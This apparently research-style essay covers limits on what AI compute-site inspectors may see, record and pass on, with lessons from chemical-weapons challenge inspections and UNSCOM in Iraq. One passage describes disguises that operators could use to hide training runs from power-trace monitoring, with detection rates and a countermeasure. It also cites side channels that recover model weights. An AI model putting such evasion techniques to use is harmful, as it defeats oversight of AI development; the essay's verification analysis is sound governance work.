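# Limiting what AI inspectors may act on beyond the safety questions they examine

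## What inspectors at an AI lab might find by accident, and what a rule can restrict

In an AI inspection, someone with non-public access checks whether a company or government is following a rule about how it builds or runs AI systems. The inspector may be a state official, a staff member of an international body or a hired auditor. The inspection may take place at a laboratory's offices or at a compute site, a data centre whose chips train or run AI models. A written mandate sets out the questions the inspection may examine, such as how many chips the site holds or whether any training run used more computation than the law allows.

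An inspector with access to an AI lab will also learn things they were not sent to find. These might include a trade secret, a sign of an unrelated crime or a government secret, and someone has to decide in advance what the inspector may do with them. The tests for any limit on inspectors are whether it makes the inspected party more willing to cooperate and whether it helps or hinders the inspection in finding what it was meant to find. A limit can increase cooperation while weakening the inspection, as when a company gladly admits an inspector because the inspector can no longer see much.

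### What an inspection looks at

The simplest inspections check a data centre's hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect inspectors to confirm the data centre's layout, its hardware inventory and the connections between machines, and to return for spot checks. They think it very unlikely that someone walking through with only human senses would pick up anything highly sensitive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower inspection, in which inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

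But counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. To find that out, an inspector needs training logs, code, tests of the models themselves and conversations with staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research, including automated screening of code, experiment logs and research documents, full-time auditors inside the company, and monitoring software on employees' work devices. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

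Evidence of this kind comes mixed with other information. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "bundling problem" for the fact that it is often hard to share one piece of information without sharing others, because it needs its context to be believable. Showing a driver's licence to prove one's age also reveals everything else printed on the card. A training log that proves how much computation a run used will usually also list the settings that made the run work. The security cameras that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes for data centres, to guard against chip tampering, would also film visitors.

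A physical measurement can reveal more than an inspector set out to learn. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 930 five-second power traces while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (the running of a finished model) and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, on models absent from its training data. Such a probe gives an inspector no access to files, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes its calculations. *Energon* (2025) reports that popular language models each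 leave a distinct power trace, which varies with the number of layers and attention heads. Working out such things from compliance data is collateral inference, and a skilled analyst could do it later from a recording, without any snooping by the inspector.

### An imagined inspection

Suppose a law caps any undeclared training run at 10^25 arithmetic operations. An inspector visits a compute site that has 20,000 chips. Her mandate is only to determine whether an undeclared run above the cap took place there in the past six months. She asks for the chip inventory, the scheduler's logs (records of which job ran on which chips, and for how long), the code for the largest jobs, and the messages of the team that operates the cluster.

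In the code, the inspector finds an unpublished training method that produces an equally good model with about half the computation. In the messages, a finance executive asks an engineer to keep quiet about a failed model until the company has sold shares to investors, which looks like securities fraud. The logs show 3,000 chips running jobs with no description. The site manager explains that this is a classified government workload and that she isn't cleared to know more.

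Inspectors at an AI lab could plausibly come across military or commercial work by accident. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* names three partnerships that put advanced models into military tools: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, notes that one computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

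Only the fraud messages are clearly outside the mandate. The training method is a borderline case, because the inspector has to read the code to check the operation count and because, as Daley observes, greater algorithmic efficiency can let a run that obeys the cap produce the result the cap was meant to prevent. A regulator who never hears of such methods will keep a cap that no longer works.

The classified workload bears most directly on the mandate. Harack and colleagues point out that a site's computing power is finite, so the more of it the inspector can account for, the less is left for undeclared work. Here 3,000 chips remain unaccounted for. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that peak, together they would perform roughly 1.9 × 10^25 operations over 180 days, nearly twice the cap. She cannot answer her one question without some assurance about those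 chips, which the secrecy rules prevent her from getting.

### Seeing, recording, keeping, passing on, acting

A rule can restrict what information an inspector sees, records, keeps or passes on, and what she or anyone else does with it. Rules about seeing and recording are access limits, because they keep information from the inspector. Rules about keeping, passing on and acting are use limits, which govern information she already has.

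A rule can restrict what inspectors see. The company can cover a screen or remove a file, or it can use an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Trask and colleagues give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents. Scher describes a software version, in which automated code review would report only compliance findings and show human inspectors no proprietary detail. Scher concedes that this is difficult because outsiders must be able to confirm that the right review ran every time and that nobody tricked the reviewing AI.

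A rule can restrict recording by letting the inspector read the log but not copy it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a more elaborate arrangement, in which network taps capture the evidence and commit it to a record, and separate machines cut off from any network evaluate random samples. The commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data, which lets the company keep its own records but not alter them unnoticed. A cruder limit is to record less. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but thinning the traces 256-fold, to about 39,000 samples a second, barely reduced their classifier's performance. A rule could fix the probe at the lower rate, though their experiment did not test whether the thinner trace would also hide a model's design.

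Deletion dates matter more in inspections of AI than in most others because, as Daley argues, the inspected party has to consider what future AI systems will infer from data stored now. However, a deleted record cannot help to reopen a case.

A **referral** sends an incidental discovery to another authority that may act on it. The inspector in the example might refer the fraud messages to the securities regulator. But the inspector could also refer the training method to a ministry that favors a rival firm, so a rule on referrals has to name recipients as well as subjects.

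A rule may allow information to be shared but forbid acting on it in certain ways, such as imposing a fine, opening a new investigation or planning a cyberattack on the site. Purpose limitation, the rule that information may be used only for the purpose it was collected for, can restrict keeping information, passing it on and acting on it all at once.

Use immunity is easily confused with access and use limits, which bind the inspector and whoever receives her findings. Immunity is a promise to the person who disclosed something that the authorities will not use the disclosure, or evidence derived from it, against that person. If a use limit only bars the inspector from sending the executive's messages to the regulator, the regulator can still demand them from the company and bring a case. If the executive has use immunity for what he handed over, prosecutors need evidence from another source.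 Immunity does nothing to protect the training method, because there the company fears a competitor.

The best point at which to restrict each discovery depends on when the harm happens. The fraud messages don't harm the company until somebody passes them on, so a limit on use is enough to protect it (whether anyone outside the company should want that protection is a separate question). A training method is harder to protect because an inspector who has learned it cannot give it back. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem, since little beyond the threat of legal or social sanctions stops someone who has received information from misusing it. Differences in pay make the problem worse. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year,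 against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. They expect AI inspectors to be people whom the industry would like to hire, and an inspector who changes employers still knows the method, whatever she signed. For the classified workload, merely seeing its size or location may do the damage, so only a limit on access helps.

### Transparency against security

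The most developed argument for why supporters of strong inspections should accept limits comes from the study of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when a deal would leave both sides better off. Their explanation is that access which gives assurance can also expose weaknesses. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state could dispel that fear by opening its territory.

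In their model one state may arm and another may watch. Let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt to arm. The first state will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Success brings W, whereas a punished cheat would get V, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss, which is the surplus S that the deal creates, weighted by the chance that the attempt comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the monitor catches it. Solving for τ gives the least monitoring that will deter cheating.

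Openness also has an upper limit, because the watching state learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would do better to exploit them than to keep the deal. An agreement that rests on inspections is possible only if the minimum openness it needs is no higher than this limit. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring leaked nothing of military value, there would always be a workable deal, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. How much leaks depends largely on which other secrets are kept in the same place, or "colocated", in their term. The 3,000 classified chips are an example, and Harack and colleagues advise states to keep military hardware and AI infrastructure apart for this reason.

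On this account, a good limit lets the inspected side accept more inspection. But the obstacle in the model is that the watching state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, and a use limit is such a promise. Access limits should therefore matter more than use limits between hostile states. Between a company and a regulator in a country with working courts, a use limit may be quite useful. The theory applies only in part to that relationship, because Coe and Vaynman do not model it and a company fears lost sales and lawsuits more than military defeat.

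The history of arms control gives some support for limiting what inspectors can learn. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen. From outside, a refusal meant to hide weakness looks much like guilt. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. It allowed resident inspectors at one production site on each side, and a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Thirty Americans lived beside that factory, at Votkinsk, for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues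 recount. The narrower access was probably not the only reason the Soviet Union agreed. Coe and Vaynman attribute its change of mind largely to political leaders who had come to suspect their generals of using secrecy to cover waste and incompetence.

Daley argues that better instruments improve collateral inference as well as detection, so they may not ease the trade-off even if they let analysts work with less access. A run of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. He says an inspected party that fears such inferences hands over less, which leaves the monitor less certain. The monitor then asks for more, which increases the fear. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the compliance answer from everything else and let the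 inspected party check what was collected, retained and disclosed. He calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state, and admits that no such safeguard limits what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets a monitor verify compliance with less access, but it also makes each piece of access more revealing. The logic alone does not determine which effect is larger. Daley argues that the second is, but does not measure it. In the case of the missile sensor, technology helped because the designers built the sensor to answer only one question.

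### Two opposite worries

If an inspector is free to use whatever she finds, the company's lawyers will treat every document she might read as a future exhibit. Staff will take awkward conversations off their work devices and write less down. This also hurts the safety inquiry, because researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, as Scher notes, and inspectors rely on those records. Interviews will suffer too. Harack and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings the inspected party can keep away anyone who witnessed a violation, or employ only people it trusts to stay silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that interviews focus on treaty compliance and take place on neutral ground with privacy guarantees, presumably because an engineer who fears being asked about everything will not answer any questions. A state can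 also refuse to let inspectors in.

People who distrust limits have an equally serious case. An inspector's silence would hurt blameless investors who are about to buy those shares, and a public official who reads evidence of fraud but is barred from acting on it will look complicit when the fraud becomes public. An incidental discovery can also bear on safety. An executive willing to mislead investors about a failed model may have misled the inspector about a successful one, and a strict rule against acting on the messages could stop her from asking whether that happened.

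Secrecy claims are the harder problem, because an inspector who can't see the shielded material can't easily tell a false claim from a true one. A company that had broken the cap could hide it by running the job on the 3,000 chips and calling the work classified. The usual compromise is managed access, under which the inspected party may shield sensitive items but must help settle the compliance question in some other way. For those chips, inspectors might use a power probe, which could distinguish training from inference without anyone reading the code. The probe would not show what the chips had done over the past six months, and an operator who knew that the inspector could see only power use would have an incentive to disguise it. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four such disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested their detector on each disguise after hardening it against the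 other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training runs under three of the four. The fourth disguise hides small weight updates among long stretches of inference, and it reduced the detection rate to between 48% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval). Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%, on a single chip in a laboratory.

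## Chemical weapons inspections: limiting what inspectors see

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a procedure for managed access, with deadlines and a list of what the inspected side may cover up. The treaty took effect in April 1997 and bans making, storing or using chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and most of their visits are routine checks of sites that governments have declared. In a challenge inspection, one member state accuses another of cheating and names a site, declared or not. The OPCW then sends a team there at short notice.

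Chemical inspections share some of the difficulties of AI inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that for most chemicals they have to rely on something closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Honest plant operators also want to keep their production methods and customer lists from competitors, and some plants do secret work for their governments.

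### The accusation

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), usually called the Verification Annex, contains the rules for each step. Twenty-eight experts from eight countries met in Washington in 2002 to try out these rules on an invented case. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes the case, in which the United States suspects a country called Erehwon of making chemical weapons at an undeclared industrial complex of about 700 acres. The US evidence is a tip that an American doctor heard from a plant worker, an intercepted phone call between two managers, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

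The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, the body of 41 governments that oversees compliance from day to day. The request must name the country and the point of entry, describe the site, and specify which treaty provisions the accused may have broken. It must also give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. Sharing this information can harm the accuser, since a state that cites an intercepted call reveals that someone is monitoring the other side's phones.

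The Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and an absence has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought a successful block extremely unlikely.

The team's mandate is based on the accusation. Workshop participants expected the Director-General to word it loosely so that inspectors could follow up on what they found, but participants also warned that a vague mandate could leave the original suspicion unresolved, however well the inspected state cooperated. Citizens of the accusing and inspected states may not serve on the team. The accusing state may send an observer, who can advise the inspectors and talk to its embassy, but the inspected state decides how much of the site the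 observer sees.

For a site that the accused state has never declared, these are the main time limits.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The accused state learns the location of the site |
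| Within 12 hours of arrival | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours of arrival | It accepts the boundary the accuser asked for or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | It brings the team to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | It gives the team access inside |
| 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | The inspection itself |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
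| Within 20 days of the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |

### From the airport to the gate

The accusing state draws a boundary around the area it wants inspected, at least ten metres outside any building. If the inspected state objects, it can propose a different boundary, but the new one must contain all of the original area. The workshop distrusted larger areas because they put inspectors watching from the edge farther from the buildings they care about and give the inspected state more places to put things it has moved. If the two sides haven't agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the inspected state's boundary applies.

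Including the advance notice, five days can pass between when a state learns which site is under suspicion and when inspectors enter it. The US Defense Department considered the 108 hours an absolute right of the inspected state, a reading that Tucker reports as controversial. The delay gives the inspected state time to find out who owns the site, obtain a map and put away unrelated secrets, but a state that is cheating could also use it to remove evidence.

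Inspectors get access to declared sites faster than to undeclared ones. The host must bring the team to the site boundary within 24 hours, and for most kinds of declared site the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours. An AI agreement could similarly give inspectors quick entry to registered compute sites whose access rules the parties had already settled.

To compensate for the delay, the host and then the inspectors watch the exits. The host first keeps its own record of departing vehicles. According to Tucker, the OPCW had no confidence at all in this procedure. The inspection team takes over when it arrives and may inspect vehicles, again under managed access, but it may not search people or departing personal cars. In a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed while the team was watching the gates, and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors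 concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

That choice made sense for a team looking for chemicals, but it would work poorly at a compute site, where someone could carry the evidence out on a drive in their pocket or send it over a network. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let officials inspect people as well as vehicles, but searches at the gate can't stop an operator from deleting a log.

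### Behind the gate

Before the team enters, site staff explain the layout, and the host points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan, and the two sides negotiate over access to each place. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data;
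- limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of their breakdown products;
- make inspectors pick a set number or share of the buildings or rooms at random;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Each of these measures limits access, and a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion by other means. For example, it might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. It may invoke national security, but not to hide a breach of the treaty.

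Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive effective method. They may not look for or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected breach unless the host asks them to. They may not keep anything they collect and later find irrelevant.

It is not entirely clear who makes the final decision on access. The Verification Annex gives the host a right to take protective measures but also requires the host and inspectors to negotiate the extent of access. According to Tucker's summary, the host can use a protective technique only if the inspectors agree to it. Their agreement probably matters less than this suggests, because the host controls physical access to the site.

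### What inspectors may take home

A second annex, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), or Confidentiality Annex, governs what inspectors do with what they learn. It allows inspection reports to contain only facts relevant to compliance. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sets out in detail how to protect confidential information. Inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave personal belongings outside, because a chemist could work out from dust on a sleeve what the plant makes. Equipment that can't be cleaned well enough may have to stay at the plant.

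An inspector who comes across an unrelated secret may not record it or pass it on, even to the rest of the team. If a record exists anyway, the OPCW must return it to the host or destroy it under the host's supervision. Under these rules, the inspector at the imagined compute site would have to leave the fraud messages where they were and tell no one.

Her one recourse would be the rule that the host cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if inspectors still maintain, after consulting the host, that it bears on compliance. If she had grounds to think the same executive had lied to her about the chips, she could argue that his messages were relevant. So the host has more control than the inspectors over what they see, but less over what they report.

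OPCW staff in The Hague classify confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to how much harm a leak would do. Unlabeled sensitive material from an inspection gets the highest level. The level determines how carefully staff must guard a document, but even senior staff may read it only if they need it for their work. The OPCW records who opens each file, stores information about sites under codes, and gives a state at least 30 days' notice before a new employee gets access to information about that state.

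Passing confidential information to an outside body normally requires the written consent of the state concerned and a decision by the member states. The recipient must need the information for a role in carrying out the treaty, which would rule out a securities regulator or an environment ministry. Member states widened the rules in 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Trapp explains that the decision also lets the OPCW give evidence to United Nations investigators, and one group of those investigators can share it with national prosecutors. Although this evidence concerns attacks that the treaty bans, rather than something inspectors found by chance, some members objected that the decision in effect amended the treaty. A state that had accepted inspections on one understanding of their use could reasonably worry that another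 vote might change that use again.

Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, regardless of motive or harm. The Director-General must investigate whenever a member state alleges one. Serving staff face discipline, and former staff can lose pension money and future OPCW employment. After a serious breach, the Director-General may lift a person's immunity so that a national court can try the case. The threat of losing a pension would do little to deter an AI inspector who had an offer from a leading company, given the pay gap that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe.

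In 2019, an internal engineering assessment leaked from the OPCW's investigation of the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, in which about 43 people died, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The assessment disputed part of the official account. In 2020, the OPCW's investigators concluded that two former inspectors had violated their duty to protect confidential information. The leak revealed a disagreement over the evidence, not trade secrets. Confidentiality rules written to reassure the host can also stop inspectors from speaking out when they think the organisation has reached the wrong conclusion.

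### Keeping other regulators off the team

These duties bind the OPCW's staff but do little to restrain the host country's officials, who escort the inspectors around the site. An ordinary chemical company may fear those officials more than the inspectors. A plant that has never made a weapon can still have a leaking tank or a missing guard rail, and a manager who expects a fine for it has a reason to keep everyone out.

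The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law, from accompanying an inspection team. It also protects confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial and financial information. The definition covers chemical structures, plant designs and operating methods, which a chemical inspector could hardly avoid noticing.

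The bar keeps away the officials most likely to recognise an unrelated offence and pursue it, which is simpler than letting them in and telling them to disregard what they saw. But it restricts who takes part rather than how they use what they learn, so by itself it doesn't stop another official from noticing the leaking tank and mentioning it to a colleague. It may also deprive the inspection of some expertise, because a person who knows a plant's waste streams might be good at spotting a chemical that shouldn't be there. An AI law could similarly keep securities and competition officials off inspection teams, which would reassure the finance executive but not protect the training method.

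Companies in the United States can also refuse entry unless the government obtains a criminal warrant stating where the inspectors want to go and why. A site with three unwilling owners needs three warrants. Tucker notes that most other countries do not require a magistrate's warrant. The U.S. Commerce and State Departments proposed regulations on samples, records and inspections in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), more than two years after the treaty took effect.

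### Rehearsals and routine visits

Governments began rehearsing challenge inspections before the treaty existed. In June 1992, Spain sent a report on a trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, where states were negotiating the text. By 2002, at least eight countries had held trials, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OPCW reported the end of a US trial in August 2001.

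The British trials suggested that hosts could protect their secrets during an inspection. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided its owners prepared carefully. He also advised hosts to use the paperwork that domestic regulators already require. Trust was a harder problem than secrecy. When hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected they were being led. In one exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse them of concealment.

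The trials are less informative about detection. Walker offers practical advice but does not say how often a team found a violation that the organisers had hidden. Some problems would also hamper an inspection even if the host covered nothing. The teams had only about ten members, too few for a large military or industrial site. At a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse no more than about seven samples on site in the 84 hours.

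Routine inspections have a much longer record. Between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and visited more than 2,000 industrial sites. By 2019 it had carried out more than 7,000 inspections. Governments and chemical companies can evidently tolerate regular visits from foreign inspectors under strict confidentiality rules. It is uncertain how much the rules contributed to this, because member states are legally required to admit the inspectors. Routine visits are also cooperative checks of what a government has declared, so a smooth visit is little evidence of how a state would behave if accused.

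### A procedure that nobody used

By 2021, twenty-four years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but, as Trapp points out, never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a breach of the treaty.

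Tucker gives three reasons why states hold back from requesting inspections: political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Limits on access may also discourage requests, since a state has less reason to accept the political consequences if it expects an inconclusive result. But the case of Syria suggests that these limits were not the main obstacle.

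Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta and under threat of Western military strikes. The Executive Council then told the OPCW to inspect any further site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such an inspection. No state used this stronger procedure, which suggests that the ordinary procedure's weakness was not what had put states off. Trapp argues that governments held back because they feared the political risk, and because a failed investigation could have damaged the procedure itself.

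Instead, the OPCW set up two special missions with the Syrian government's consent. The missions went ahead without terms of reference agreed among the member states. They depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left them open to charges of bias. Access rules that the parties agree on in advance can protect inspectors as well as hosts.

The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014. President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026) and fell from power in December 2024. In September 2026, with a new government in Damascus, the OPCW confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria had either left those bombs out of its declaration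 or acquired them afterwards. In both cases, it took a change of government to get them destroyed, after eleven years of inspection by consent had failed to do so.

Money now limits inspections too. The workshop had assumed that a single challenge inspection would force the OPCW to cut back its routine visits. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

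### Somewhere to hide

There is no challenge inspection to examine, so the argument that managed access protects violators depends on how its techniques would work. In the invented Erehwon inspection, the host offers the team five randomly chosen rooms out of fifteen in a laboratory that does confidential government work. If the violation is in one room, the team has a one-in-three chance of picking it. Several participants argued that the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms. Random selection works best on spaces that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. It would suit racks of identical chips but not the offices of a research team.

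Limits on sampling have a more serious flaw because they can keep inspectors from detecting a chemical weapon. The OPCW's portable analyser runs software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, it shows only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present, and the chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine is working. The software also ignores any substance that is not on the treaty's lists. Novichok agents were not listed when they were used in the 2018 Salisbury attack, and member states began the first amendment to add chemicals only afterwards. An AI inspection that searched only for named methods would have the same gap and could miss an unpublished training technique. The workshop preferred to let inspectors run the full analysis with the host in the room.

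Defenders of managed access reply that a host cannot use it to conceal things without the inspectors noticing. Inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation the host gave, and how far this allowed them to fulfil their mandate. The British trials support this reply, because if there is nearly always some safe way to show a building, a state that offers none looks guilty. Partial refusals are harder to judge, because an honest host and a cheat may cover the same computer and give the same explanation.

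A violator may still be better off refusing access, even if the refusal goes on record. The workshop thought that a state with filled chemical munitions in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out, since discovery would harm it more than refusal. The consequences of refusal depend on the Executive Council, which needs a two-thirds majority to act. In 2017, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW attributed chemical attacks to Syrian government forces. The Council received two opposing draft decisions on how to respond and agreed on neither. Since it could not act on a finding that a member had used chemical weapons, it is unlikely to act on a report that a member refused inspectors access.

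A national AI regulator need not depend on such a vote. The law could set the consequences of withholding information in advance, for example by treating any chips a company will not account for as if they had been used to train an undeclared model.

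## Iraq and Iran: when inspection findings are said to reach military intelligence

Managed access protects things a host can cover up, but inspectors who search for hidden weapons also learn things that can't be covered, such as which guards protect which building and who gives them orders. Iraq in the 1990s and Iran in 2025 each accused inspectors of passing what they learned to governments that then bombed the country.

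### Borrowed staff and borrowed equipment

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, took on the nuclear programme. The IAEA could form a team largely from its own experts, but UNSCOM had no staff and had to ask governments to lend it some.

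UNSCOM also borrowed equipment. According to Time, it asked governments in 1992 for help tracking Iraq's chemical and biological weapons work, and the US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew. The United States also supplied detailed satellite photographs. More than 40 countries helped, many of them with intelligence. The governments with the most to lend were often the most interested in Iraq's other secrets, and officers on loan would eventually go back to work for their own governments.

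UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. American officials later pointed out that the Iraqi organisations guarding the weapons also guarded the regime. Anyone listening for information about the weapons would therefore also hear about the regime's security. Coe and Vaynman call this problem colocation, and in this case Iraq had created it.

Scott Ritter, an American who led UNSCOM's work against Iraqi concealment, said his team learned a great deal about presidential security but would "dump" anything that concerned Saddam Hussein's personal safety. That was a sensible rule for incidental discoveries. But the article archived by Global Policy Forum also describes a major American role in interpreting the data, and inspectors cannot discard copies held by others.

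### What came out in 1999

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for spying on Saddam Hussein's government. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the mission. They denied that the United States and UNSCOM had worked together to overthrow Saddam.

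The administration also confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave the relevant parts of the intercepts to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. A government hostile to Iraq therefore held what the intercepts revealed beyond the inspectors' mandate.

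The people involved disagreed about who had run the surveillance. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, said that the UN inspectors did. Ritter agreed about the early years but said that the United States took over in March 1998, with Butler's approval. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler as denying that UNSCOM had facilitated spying. But a White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

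In March, The Washington Post made a more serious allegation, that the United States had run a second eavesdropping operation, hidden it from UNSCOM and aimed it at information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they knew nothing of it, and that American spokesmen would not comment directly. The three denials do little to refute the story, because it described an operation that the UN did not know about.

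The evidence that inspectors' intelligence guided air strikes is weaker still. In December 1998 Butler reported on Iraq's failure to cooperate, and the United States and Britain cited his report when they bombed the country. *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* (McLaughlin, 1999), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, alleges that the attackers used intelligence from the inspectors to choose targets in an attempt to kill Saddam. The claim is plausible given what the United States had admitted to keeping, but the admissions do not establish it. Ritter separately alleged that Butler's last inspections were a "set-up" to justify the bombing.

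UNSCOM's ties to American and Israeli intelligence cannot explain all of Iraq's behaviour. In September 1991, Iraqi soldiers held UN inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days in a dispute over documents the team had found. Ritter dates close cooperation between UNSCOM and the CIA from 1992, after that standoff. Iraq also denied until 1995 that it had a programme to make biological weapons. Iraqi officials had complained about the intelligence ties for years, and suspicion may have hardened a refusal to cooperate that had other causes. But a government with weapons to hide would have made the same complaint.

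The revelations did more obvious damage at the UN. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats doubted the inspection system or Butler's chairmanship would survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq.

### A one-way rule for intelligence

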